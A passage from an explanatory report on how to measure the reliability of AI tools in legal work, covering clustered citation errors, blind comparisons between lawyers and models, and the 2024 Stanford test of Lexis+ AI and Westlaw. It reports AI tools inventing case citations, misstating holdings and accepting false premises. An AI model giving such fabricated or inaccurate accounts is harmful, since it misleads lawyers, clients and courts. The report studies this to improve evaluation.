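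Health researchers make the same correction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* covers how to decide from blood samples whether a region is nearly free of a parasite, and its formula also allows for false alarms. If a share *p* of people are infected, and a test detects a share *b* of them and wrongly flags a share *a* of healthy people, the expected number of positives among *N* people is *N*[*a* + (*b* − *a*)*p*].

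People who judge AI tools raise false alarms too. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of memos, and the judge catches half of those failures but also wrongly faults 2% of the sound memos. In 100 memos she will count between four and five failures on average, close to the true figure of five. But about two of those will be sound memos, and she will have missed two or three bad ones, so she will misjudge what the tool gets wrong.

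### How small risks add up

A failure rate depends on what is counted. Suppose each citation in a brief has a 1% chance of being fabricated, and the brief has 20 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are real is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A court that checked every citation would therefore find at least one fabrication in about 18% of briefs, but a lawyer who spot-checked one citation per brief would find one in only about 1%.

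Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A tool that finds nothing useful in its database may invent several cases for the same point, and a false premise in the request can cause errors throughout a memo. In the survey of federal judges described earlier, one clerk's test produced ten fake cases out of eleven. If each citation had an independent 1% chance of being fake, a result that bad would occur about once in ten billion billion memos. The tool's error rate may well have been much higher than 1%, but it is also likely that the fake cases shared a cause.

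Clustering changes how many briefs are affected but not the average number of fabricated citations, which is 0.2 per brief here. If no brief had more than one, 20% of briefs would be affected. That is the maximum, so the 18% figure is close to the worst case. If fabrications came in groups of four, 5% of briefs would be affected. If every citation in a bad brief were fake, only 1% would be, and those briefs would be easy to spot.

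Clustered errors also make a trial less informative than it looks. A lawyer who checks 300 citations and finds them all real may think she has ruled out an error rate above 1%. But if the citations came from 15 memos, and fabrications tend to occur in the same memos, she has something closer to 15 independent observations, and up to 18% of memos could still contain fabrications.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

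A large test of easy questions shows how strongly errors can cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged the questions in families of four. Questions in a family share the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strict score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

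The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 86% of families on average. A short trial would mostly have shown the single-try accuracy. If errors had been independent, models that got 97% of answers right would have passed only about 61% of families. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain families, and they got others right every time.

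These scores don't give a failure rate for everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a lawyer working with plain text would see few of them. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. That figure isn't comparable with the models' 86%, because the raters didn't have to get 16 answers right in a row.

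Tests of AI agents on longer tasks have found larger gaps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of attempts and completed 47% of the tasks every time. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed almost no task all 20 times, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. A lawyer who reruns a disappointing request and judges the best answer is measuring something like how often a model succeeds at least once.

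*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one of Anthropic's Sonnet models five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times, so a single pass could not show whether it would pass that task every time. Average scores barely changed between runs because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. The share of tasks with varying results was itself hard to measure. It was 25% in one set of runs and 46% in another, though both used the same setup and the same 50 of these tasks.

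The standard measure of consistency also needs more data than a short trial supplies. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a formula to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds *k* times in a row from its number of successes in *n* runs. For an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%. The paper presents this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. The formula is right on average over many trials, but with ten runs its estimate jumps from 2.2% for eight successes to 20% for nine and 100% for ten.

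### Winning most comparisons and losing overall

Suppose a law firm compares 100 of the tool's memos with a lawyer's. The tool's memo is better in 75 cases and worse in 20, and in the other 5 it fabricates an authority. If the firm scores a better memo as +1, a worse one as −1 and a fabrication as −*c*, the total is 75 − 20 − 5*c*, or 55 − 5*c*. The tool has a win rate of 75%, but the firm is worse off using it if *c* is greater than 11.

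Whether 11 is a lot depends on what happens to the memo. If a better memo is worth about an hour of a lawyer's time, the tool does more harm than good when a fabrication takes more than 11 hours to deal with. A sanctions hearing could easily take longer than that, whereas a fake case that a colleague spots in a draft might take half an hour to fix.

The firm would probably not learn this from a short trial. If the tool fabricates something in 5% of memos, a trial of ten memos has a 60% chance of containing no fabrications, and the tool wins seven or eight of the ten on average. Even a trial of 100 memos gives only a rough estimate. Five fabrications in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. If the other scores stay the same, the break-even cost is about 34 at the lower rate and 5 at the higher one. The actual cost of a fabrication is also uncertain, because five examples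 may not include one of the rare catastrophic failures that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns about.

This assumes that the lawyer never makes a serious error herself. If 2 of her 100 memos contain equally serious errors, the tool's net advantage is 55 − 3*c*, and the break-even value of *c* rises to about 18. If she makes 5 such errors, the tool comes out ahead however large *c* is. The firm has probably never measured her failure rate, and measuring it would take as many memos as measuring the tool's.

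Suppose the firm also checks each memo against its sources. Checking costs 0.2 per memo, catches four fabrications in five, and leaves 1 unit of repair work for each one caught. For 100 memos containing five fabrications, the firm pays 20 for checking and 4 for repairs, and one fabrication gets through. If that fabrication costs *c*, the net benefit is 31 − *c*. Checking is worthwhile when *c* is more than 6, and the tool remains worthwhile until *c* reaches 31. But if checking costs 0.5 per memo, the net benefit falls to 1 − *c*, which leaves almost none of the tool's advantage.

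A fair comparison requires checking the lawyer's memos in the same way as the tool's. The table shows the tool's net advantage per 100 memos, assuming that checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of serious errors, whether the lawyer or the tool made them.

| Arrangement | Serious error costs 5 | Costs 20 | Costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification; lawyer makes no serious errors | +30 | −45 | −195 |
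| No verification; lawyer makes 2 | +40 | −5 | −95 |
| Tool's memos verified; lawyer makes none | +26 | +11 | −19 |
| Both verified; lawyer makes 2 | +50 | +41 | +23 |

With the same win rate throughout, the tool can be a bad purchase or a very good one.

### Chosen tasks, single runs and old versions

Professionals rarely choose test tasks at random. A lawyer is likely to pick a matter she has just finished, because she knows the answer, or a question that is easy to state. Suppose 80% of her work is routine and the tool fails on 1% of it, while the other 20% is unusual and the tool fails on 20% of that, for an overall failure rate of 4.8%. The tool would complete ten routine tasks without a failure 90% of the time, but ten tasks drawn at random only 61% of the time. Even if it completed three hundred routine tasks without a failure, she would learn nothing about how it handles the unusual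 ones. The upper limit on the failure rate must also be calculated separately for each kind of work. If only three of her ten tasks involved case research and the tool failed on none of them, the 95% upper limit for case research is 63%.

People who enjoy catching a machine out have the opposite problem, because their trick questions exaggerate how often it fails in ordinary use.

A trial that runs each task once can't show how much results vary by chance or with the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings with the same meaning. Results varied between identical runs even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. The agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones,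 perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

A firm should still use most of its runs on new tasks, and repeat only a smaller sample to find out whether failures are predictable. For Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* attributes 78% of the variation in scores to differences between tasks and the rest to differences between runs of the same task. With those figures, 100 runs give an average score with a standard error of about 4 percentage points if each run uses a different task, and about 9 points if 20 tasks are run five times each.

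Finally, a trial covers one version of a tool. The vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and the law changes too. A version that is better on average may still fail on tasks that its predecessor handled well, and users who learned the old version's weaknesses may check the wrong things. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason. A firm can reuse a fixed set of tasks for these tests, as long as it also adds new ones.

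### A local trial that would measure reliability

A firm or hospital that wants to know a tool's failure rate should first decide what rate it could accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Without a limit set in advance, evaluators who see three failures can easily decide that they weren't very serious.

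The firm then draws tasks at random from a list of its past work, with enough from each type that matters. To rule out a failure rate above 5%, it needs about 60 tasks without a failure, and to rule out a rate above 1%, about 300. Requiring no failures would often reject good tools, since a tool with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 300 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger trial can rule out a rate above 1% while allowing one failure in about 470 tasks, or two in about 630.

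Lawyers should do some of the same tasks under the same conditions, so that the firm has a human baseline. Two people who don't know who wrote each memo should open every source, compare it with the sentence that cites it, and look for important authorities the memo left out.

Using two checkers matters because human judgment is also inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on examiners, including a study in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme but hardly agreed with one another or with their own earlier marks. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

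The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their tests because other researchers had found errors in them, and the agents' measured accuracy rose as a result.

Some tasks should contain a planted false premise, such as a ruling that a court never made or a drug allergy that the patient's record contradicts. Ho and Martin found one such failure by altering a single question, and 50 altered questions would show how common it is. The firm should report these results separately, because it chose how many false premises to plant. It can also add known errors to memos before reviewers see them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, *d* is roughly 60%, and the firm can correct its failure rate for the errors they probably missed. This correction is approximate, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

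The firm should run about a fifth of the tasks through the tool five times each, rewording the request in some of the runs. It should record each run, including the version of the tool, the documents the tool retrieved and the answer it gave.

The tool then goes through silent running, in which it works on real matters as they arrive, but the professionals handling them don't see its output until they have finished. Nobody can pick the easy cases, and a mistake by the tool can't hurt anyone. Silent running doesn't show whether people catch the tool's errors when using it under time pressure, so the next stage is small-scale supervised use.

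Medicine has reporting guidelines for that stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. It covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. According to the checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, researchers should state who will use the system, for which patients and at what point in their care. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains how DECIDE-AI fits with two related guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for final reports, which should include an analysis of the system's errors. A law firm could easily adapt most of this guidance.

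The main objection to checking 300 memos is the time it would take. At 20 citations each, they contain 6,000 citations, and one checker spending five minutes on each citation would need 500 hours. Few small firms or single chambers could spare that much time, and the vendor might release a new version before the checker finished. Firms or chambers could share the work, as Ho and Martin propose for courts.

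A firm that already verifies every AI-written memo before relying on it can also collect evidence about failure rates by logging each serious error it finds, along with the version of the tool. Ten lawyers who each use the tool for three memos a week would produce 300 verified memos in ten weeks, on tasks that nobody chose for the test.

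## Blind comparisons in which experts prefer the AI or cannot identify it

The law firm Ashurst ran an early blind comparison of AI tools and lawyers. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 411 of its partners, lawyers and staff tried generative AI tools. As part of these trials, four specialist lawyers judged anonymised summaries of UK court cases, some written by Ashurst's lawyers and some by the tools. According to Ashurst's *Vox PopulAI*, the panel recognised every summary a lawyer had written. For half of the AI summaries, the panel either thought a person had written them or couldn't tell.

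The experts also scored the summaries for accuracy. The lawyers' scores averaged 3.5 out of 5 and ranged from 3 to 4, while the AI's averaged 3 and ranged from 1 to 4. In two-thirds of cases the AI's accuracy score matched or beat the lawyers'. The lowest score went to an AI summary that gave the wrong verdict. The expert who read it noticed immediately, dismissed the rest of the summary and gave it 1 on all five of the study's criteria.

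On average, the tools were only half a point behind, but the wrong verdict matters more than that gap because it could mislead a client however good the other summaries were. The study was too small to show how often such mistakes happen. Each expert judged a different case, and the published percentages are consistent with as few as six AI summaries.

### Why looking human is weak evidence of being right

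Ashurst concluded that AI output "can be difficult to distinguish from human output when legally correct". That could be true of a reliable tool or an unreliable one. If experts mistook every correct summary for a lawyer's, it would be true of a tool that got 95 summaries in 100 right and of one that got only 50 right.

A user needs to know how often summaries that read like a lawyer's are correct. That depends on how many of the wrong summaries also pass as human. If half of them do, the second tool produces 75 convincing summaries, of which 25 are wrong, while the first produces 97 or 98, of which two or three are wrong. A lawyer reading one convincing summary cannot tell which tool produced it.

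Ashurst's expert caught the wrong verdict at once, but the panel had suggested the cases, so the expert may well have known the outcome already. Lawyers often ask for a summary because they haven't read the case.

The cues experts used to identify authors also had little to do with accuracy. Experts associated human work with well-chosen vocabulary and discussion of wider legal implications, but also with inconsistent spelling and grammar. Elsewhere in the trials, a participant refused to believe a tool's correct reading of a judgment because it was so novel.

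Participants reported frequent hallucinations with every tool, yet 67% of those who answered the post-trial surveys recommended adopting the tool they had used. They mostly valued the tools for first drafts, and Ashurst measured time savings of about 45% on first drafts of legal briefings. An error-prone tool can still be well worth using for that purpose if someone reliably corrects its mistakes.

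### Sixteen contracts professors

A much larger comparison, with better models, clearly favored AI. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught first-year contracts from the same casebook. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, split equally among questions about particular cases or codes, doctrinal questions, hypotheticals and policy questions.

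Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. Two AI systems also answered the questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in the summer of 2025, and Google's NotebookLM, which used RAG to draw on the casebook. A website then showed the professors questions, each with two unlabelled answers, and they chose the answer they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between two AI answers.

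The AI systems won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors. All 16 judges preferred the AI's answers overall, each choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI. The AI's advantage was about the same for every type of question, including hypotheticals, which require students to apply the law to new facts.

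Judges could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. The rate of these flags was 3.53% for the AI and 12.06% for the professors, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

To get these rates, Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of each answer's judges who had flagged it as harmful, then averaged those shares. The result is not quite the share of answers that were harmful, because a rate of 3.5% could mean that 3.5% of the AI's answers were flagged by all their judges, or that 35% were flagged by one judge in ten.

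On both quality and harm, this result counts against the thesis that head-to-head trials make AI tools look better than they are. The judges were experts who didn't know which answers were the AI's, and they flagged the AI's answers less than a third as often as their colleagues' answers. Anyone who argues that experts prefer AI only because good prose hides its serious faults would have to explain why these experts found so few when invited to look for them.

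The judges may have missed more of the AI's faults than of the professors', but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. For the AI's and the professors' answers to be equally harmful, the judges would have had to notice the professors' faults 3.4 times as often, for example by catching 90% of the professors' and only 26% of the AI's, which is hard to believe of people who teach this material. More plausibly, some flags went to answers that were hasty or incomplete rather than wrong, which would make the professors look worse than they were.

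### What the professors' result depends on

Professors were told to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Gemini also worked without outside materials. This is a fair comparison for students with a quick question after class, since a busy professor would answer in much the same way. It does not show how well the professors would have answered if they had taken more time and done research. They marked 14 of their 153 answers as having required research or covering a topic they didn't teach, and excluding those answers made almost no difference to the results.

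Length explains part of the gap. As one precaution, the researchers told the models to aim for about 90 words, based on the professors' own sample answers, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Longer answers still tended to win. In the researchers' statistical model, being one standard deviation longer nearly doubled an answer's odds of being chosen.

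Answers that were easier to read did slightly worse, as did those with more questions and prompts for the student. A confident tone made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the popular explanation that AI answers win because they sound confident.

The AI also won more often than all these features together predicted, so Salinas and colleagues think better content explains some of the preference. That is plausible, although the features were crude measures based on wording and sentence structure and could have missed other aspects of style. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in the Stanford Law School podcast *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that he found the AI's answers more complete, with edge cases and exceptions that the professors often left out.

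The researchers also argue that the judges were applying a shared professional standard, because the judges agreed with one another more than their common preference for AI would explain. This evidence seems weaker to me than the win rate.

If judges had chosen at random, with each picking Gemini's answer 76% of the time, they would have agreed on about 63% of pairs. They actually agreed on about 77% for policy questions but only 65% to 68% for the other three types. A shared preference for thorough answers could also explain some of that agreement.

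Only two of the 40 questions rested on a false premise, like the invented ruling that Ho and Martin used to expose a weakness. Forty questions are also too few to find unusual failures, however many times the judges compared the answers.

To cover newer models, Salinas and colleagues had an AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge another 42,652 comparisons, after checking that it agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the professors on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. NotebookLM and a commercial tutor, which both drew on the casebook, also ranked below plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, so retrieval didn't seem to help on these questions.

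### From office hours to filed work

The finding about quality probably applies to other legal explanations, and perhaps to the explanatory parts of a memo. Nyarko expects similar results in other subjects, although he mentions that models did less well in a colleague's earlier study of intellectual property tutoring. The low harm rate is a less reliable guide to briefs and other filed work.

One reason is that the questions concerned standard doctrine and well-known teaching cases such as *Hamer v. Sidway*. Textbooks and websites discuss these cases often, so a model is less likely to invent details about them than about an obscure decision that a brief might cite.

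A 90-word answer also contains few statements that could be wrong, and most of these answers didn't need precise citations. Even if the risk per statement were the same, a brief with 20 citations would have many more chances for error.

The judges also had an advantage because they already knew the law in question. They could notice a misstatement of first-year doctrine in the roughly 45 seconds that a comparison took in the researchers' test runs. Even an experienced partner can't spot a misstatement that quickly in a memo about an unfamiliar statute.

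Finally, the professors in this study judged an answer harmful if it would hinder learning, not if a court would sanction someone for relying on it. Salinas and colleagues limit their claims to short answers like those given in office hours, and Nyarko says they don't advocate wholesale adoption of AI tutors. He also thinks their data make blanket scepticism hard to justify, which seems right.

### Preferences against marking schemes

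Researchers can have experts mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, instead of asking which of two answers is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared the two methods on 30 tasks from practice at large law firms, such as analysing a deposition or revising an indemnity clause. They varied the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 to produce answers at three levels of quality. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers, choosing the better one for some tasks and using rubrics for others.

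Preferences recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments for each task, the resulting ranking's correlation with the intended one averaged 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics, where 1 means a perfect match. Preferences were also quicker, taking a median of about two minutes per judgment, compared with nearly five for rubrics. These results support using blind comparisons to rank overall quality.

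Individual judgments were much less dependable than the pooled ones. A lawyer choosing between two answers picked the one from the higher level 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes similar disagreement among 17 US law professors who graded the same student essays without a marking guide. The correlation between one professor's grades and the others' was 0.58. A practitioner who is the only judge of a self-test doesn't get the benefit of pooling.

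Length mattered here too. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to make them the longer ones and had lawyers judge 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the preference for better answers beyond what guessing would produce. They don't call all of this bias, because a good legal answer may need more words to cover exceptions and nuance. But a judge who favors longer answers for that reason will sometimes favor an answer that is longer without being better.

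The researchers varied quality by telling the model to change its analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. They did not plant wrong statements of law or invented cases. The study therefore shows that lawyers can recognise deeper and fuller analysis, but it does not show whether they can tell a true authority from a false one.

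One result for the AI graders suggests that a better answer can also have more faults. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the better answers earned more points for what they included but also lost more in deductions for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other shortcomings. Longer answers have more room for both merits and faults. Removing the deductions made little difference to the human graders' rankings. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, or the lawyers may have missed some faults, but the study doesn't settle which.

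Rubrics remain useful because they record why an answer scored badly. A firm concerned about invented authorities can score and report them separately, whereas a preference combines them with everything else. But rubric scores are reliable only if graders check the work, and a grader who ticks "no hallucinations" without opening a memo's sources is recording an impression.

### GDPval and the meaning of a win

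The tasks in GDPval, the OpenAI comparison described earlier, were much longer than the professors' questions. They took experts an average of seven hours, and included spreadsheets, presentations and other finished documents. The best model in the original 2025 results was Claude Opus 4.1. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's.

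Claude was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was particularly good at accuracy, including doing calculations and following instructions carefully, but had a lower win rate. A firm that chose the model with the highest win rate would therefore have passed over a particularly accurate one. That might be the right choice for a sales presentation, but probably not for a tax computation.

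GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which fits the severity ratings described earlier, in which graders most often called its losing work acceptable but weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it a general prompt to check its work for correctness, inspect the layout and avoid wordiness. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gain may reflect more accurate work, but the example shows that a vendor can raise a win rate partly by fixing flaws that graders can see.

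Win rates can also understate a model's accuracy, because poor formatting may hide good work. An expert may reasonably reject an analysis because black squares cover the page, but her choice is weak evidence of the quality of the analysis itself.

The severity ratings are more useful than the win rate for judging reliability, but they may be too favourable to the model. The tasks came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when models had less context. A professional who gives a model a vague request may therefore see more failures than the graders did.

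These win rates are over a year old, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Current rates from human graders are hard to find. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on many tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Some researchers use AI judges instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a small Gemini model to compare AI work with experts' work on GDPval tasks. In a check on one model's work, the judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. That is close to the 71% agreement between human graders, but with only 32 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

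More recent tests have also scored substance and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on long office tasks and found that the new model's analysis was better but its presentation was worse. A single win rate would have combined the two changes and could have understated the improvement in analysis.

### What expert readers miss

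An expert can spot an error just by reading if the text contradicts itself or something she knows. Otherwise she has to check a source. If a memo gives a plausible but incorrect filing deadline under an unfamiliar statute, she may miss the error no matter how slowly she reads.

Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. Nyarko, who teaches contracts, had a Claude Opus model draft a corporate charter from a term sheet, and he thought it looked fine. A colleague who specialises in venture finance told him it was "total trash". If Nyarko had been the judge in a blind comparison, the charter might have done well. This is an anecdote, however, and specialists generally considered the model's documents to be of high quality after about a week's work to give it standard industry templates and a more structured procedure.

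Length can affect judgments of correctness as well as overall preferences. In an experiment in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated a longer and a shorter version of an acknowledgment of debt, a simple document in which someone admits to owing money. On average, they rated the longer version higher for both correctness and language. It may have deserved some of this advantage, but the law supplies default rules for such documents, so a short one isn't wrong merely because it leaves more out.

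There is therefore fairly good evidence that length sways experts, since three studies found the same effect. The evidence that an assertive tone sways them is much weaker, because the professors' preferences showed no clear effect of tone. But the answers in that comparison were all short and on familiar material, and tone may matter more when readers have no other way to judge an answer.

A Polish experiment shows that legal work can look competent and still fall far short of a professional standard. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three AI models in the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge and a written part, in which candidates have two hours to draft a reasoned judgment. The researchers gave the models the same time limits and submitted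 their first attempts without corrections.

GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, 70%. The third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, ran out of time. None of the three passed the written part when the official examining committee marked it. Karp and colleagues list hallucinations, incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak argument as the main limitations, but not clumsy writing.

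Good writing could do little to raise the models' scores, because legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style together counted for only 10 of the 100 points. The marking scheme gave 30 points for using the right legal provisions, 30 for analysing the facts, 20 for the structure of the judgment and 10 for the wording of the ruling itself. A candidate with perfect style could still fail for serious errors of law, whereas a reader without a marking scheme might give style far more weight.

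The researchers also asked GPT-4o to mark the models' work using the official criteria. Its marks often differed from the committee's, so the detailed rubric was evidently not enough to make it assess the law as the examiners did.

This was not a blind test. The researchers took the exam after the human candidates had finished, so the committee probably knew which work was the AI's and may have marked it more harshly. The models are also from 2025 and worked in Polish, which has less legal text to learn from than English. The result is good evidence that a fair score on legal knowledge doesn't guarantee an adequate judgment, though we can't infer much from it about how a current model would do.

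### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding guards against experts marking work down because they believe AI wrote it, as lawyers did in the acknowledgment-of-debt experiment. The effect was strong enough that the longer version labeled as AI-written scored below the shorter version labeled as human-written, even though people generally preferred the longer one.

Blinding doesn't always work, however. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) describes an experiment in which experts marked anonymised answers to Indian legal exams, and the style of the AI's answers often led them to suspect that AI had written them. Salinas and colleagues took more care to hide the source. They deleted statements in which a model identified itself as AI, and warned the judges that praise for a good question didn't show that an answer came from AI, because many professors had also included it. None of the professors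 reported being able to identify the AI's answers. If some could, and were biased against AI, the true preference for its answers would be stronger than the study found.

Unchecked sources are a separate problem. An evaluator who doesn't open a cited source can't tell whether it supports the text, whoever wrote it. A fabricated citation may even help a memo win by making the research look thorough, and court records show that invented cases have persuaded some readers.

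A blind comparison with unbiased judges can still be unfair if the judges catch one side's errors more often than the other's. Suppose a lawyer and an AI tool each make serious errors in 5% of memos. The lawyer's errors are mostly weak arguments, and the judges catch 80% of them. The tool's errors are mostly citations of real cases that don't support its claims, and the judges catch 20% of them. The judges will then report serious errors in 4% of the lawyer's memos and 1% of the tool's. The tool will look four times as safe, although both make serious errors at the same rate.

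Nothing suggests that this happened with the contracts professors, who knew the material and were judging answers that rarely depended on a citation. It is a much more realistic concern for legal research, where the judges may not know the authorities. The opposite could also happen if lawyers have learned to look for invented cases but trust a colleague's description of a real one.

Blinding a comparison doesn't make rare failures easier to find, and a tool that wins most of its comparisons can still do more harm than good if those failures are serious enough.

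Researchers could find out how much blind judges miss by adding a second stage. After choosing, the judges would receive the sources, check both pieces of work and choose again. Researchers would then count the serious errors found only at the second stage, separately for the AI and the professionals. If few choices changed, that would be good evidence that experts' preferences can be trusted for that kind of work.

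## Tests of legal AI tools against known answers

Experts in a blind comparison can prefer a memo without opening any of the sources it cites, whereas a test against an answer key requires someone to check the answers. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the best-known test of this kind on legal research tools in the spring of 2024. They pasted 202 questions into each product, one at a time, and checked the answers against the law and the sources cited.

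### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

The researchers registered their questions publicly before running the test, so they couldn't later pick out the ones that made the tools look bad. There were four kinds of question:

- 80 on general legal research, including 20 from bar exam preparation material;
- 70 on points that differ between courts or had recently changed;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion;
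- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. AI-Assisted Research searches Westlaw's cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's lawyers.

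Graders checked whether each answer was correct, then whether the cited source supported it. Answers that passed both checks counted as accurate. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete, and the rest counted as hallucinations. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original labels on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
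|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's.

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. Among complete answers, it hallucinated in nearly half and Lexis+ AI in about a fifth. Westlaw's answers were the longest, so they had more chances to contain a false statement and lawyers had more to check.

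The tools also tended to fail in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after it had found relevant documents. One Westlaw answer cited *Robers v. United States* as holding that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Another said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

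Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but kept the statements that relied on those cases. If so, some of the claims most likely to be wrong had no citation for a lawyer to check.

The tools did best on the questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI corrected a mistaken assumption about a time limit for lawsuits and cited the updated statute. Ho and Martin later saw a newer model accept an invented ruling, so whether a false premise gets caught seems to depend on the tool and the question. The grading was also generous on these questions, because a refusal counted as correct if the tool reported that it had found no relevant sources.

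The rate of serious failures could have been higher or lower than these hallucination rates. A correct answer with a bad citation counted as a hallucination but may do no harm. The graders also accepted partial answers if everything in them was true, so an answer that left out an important exception could count as accurate.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and the company objected that this was the wrong tool for general legal research. The objection was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company granted access after the results were released, and the researchers ran the same questions on the tool in late May 2024. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.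 The first version had therefore made Thomson Reuters look both less useful and less prone to hallucination than it was.

LexisNexis kept to the narrower meaning of "hallucination" described earlier. It released a new version of its tool after the test and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The distinction is reasonable, because the 17% figure covers several kinds of error and doesn't measure how often Lexis+ AI invented a case.

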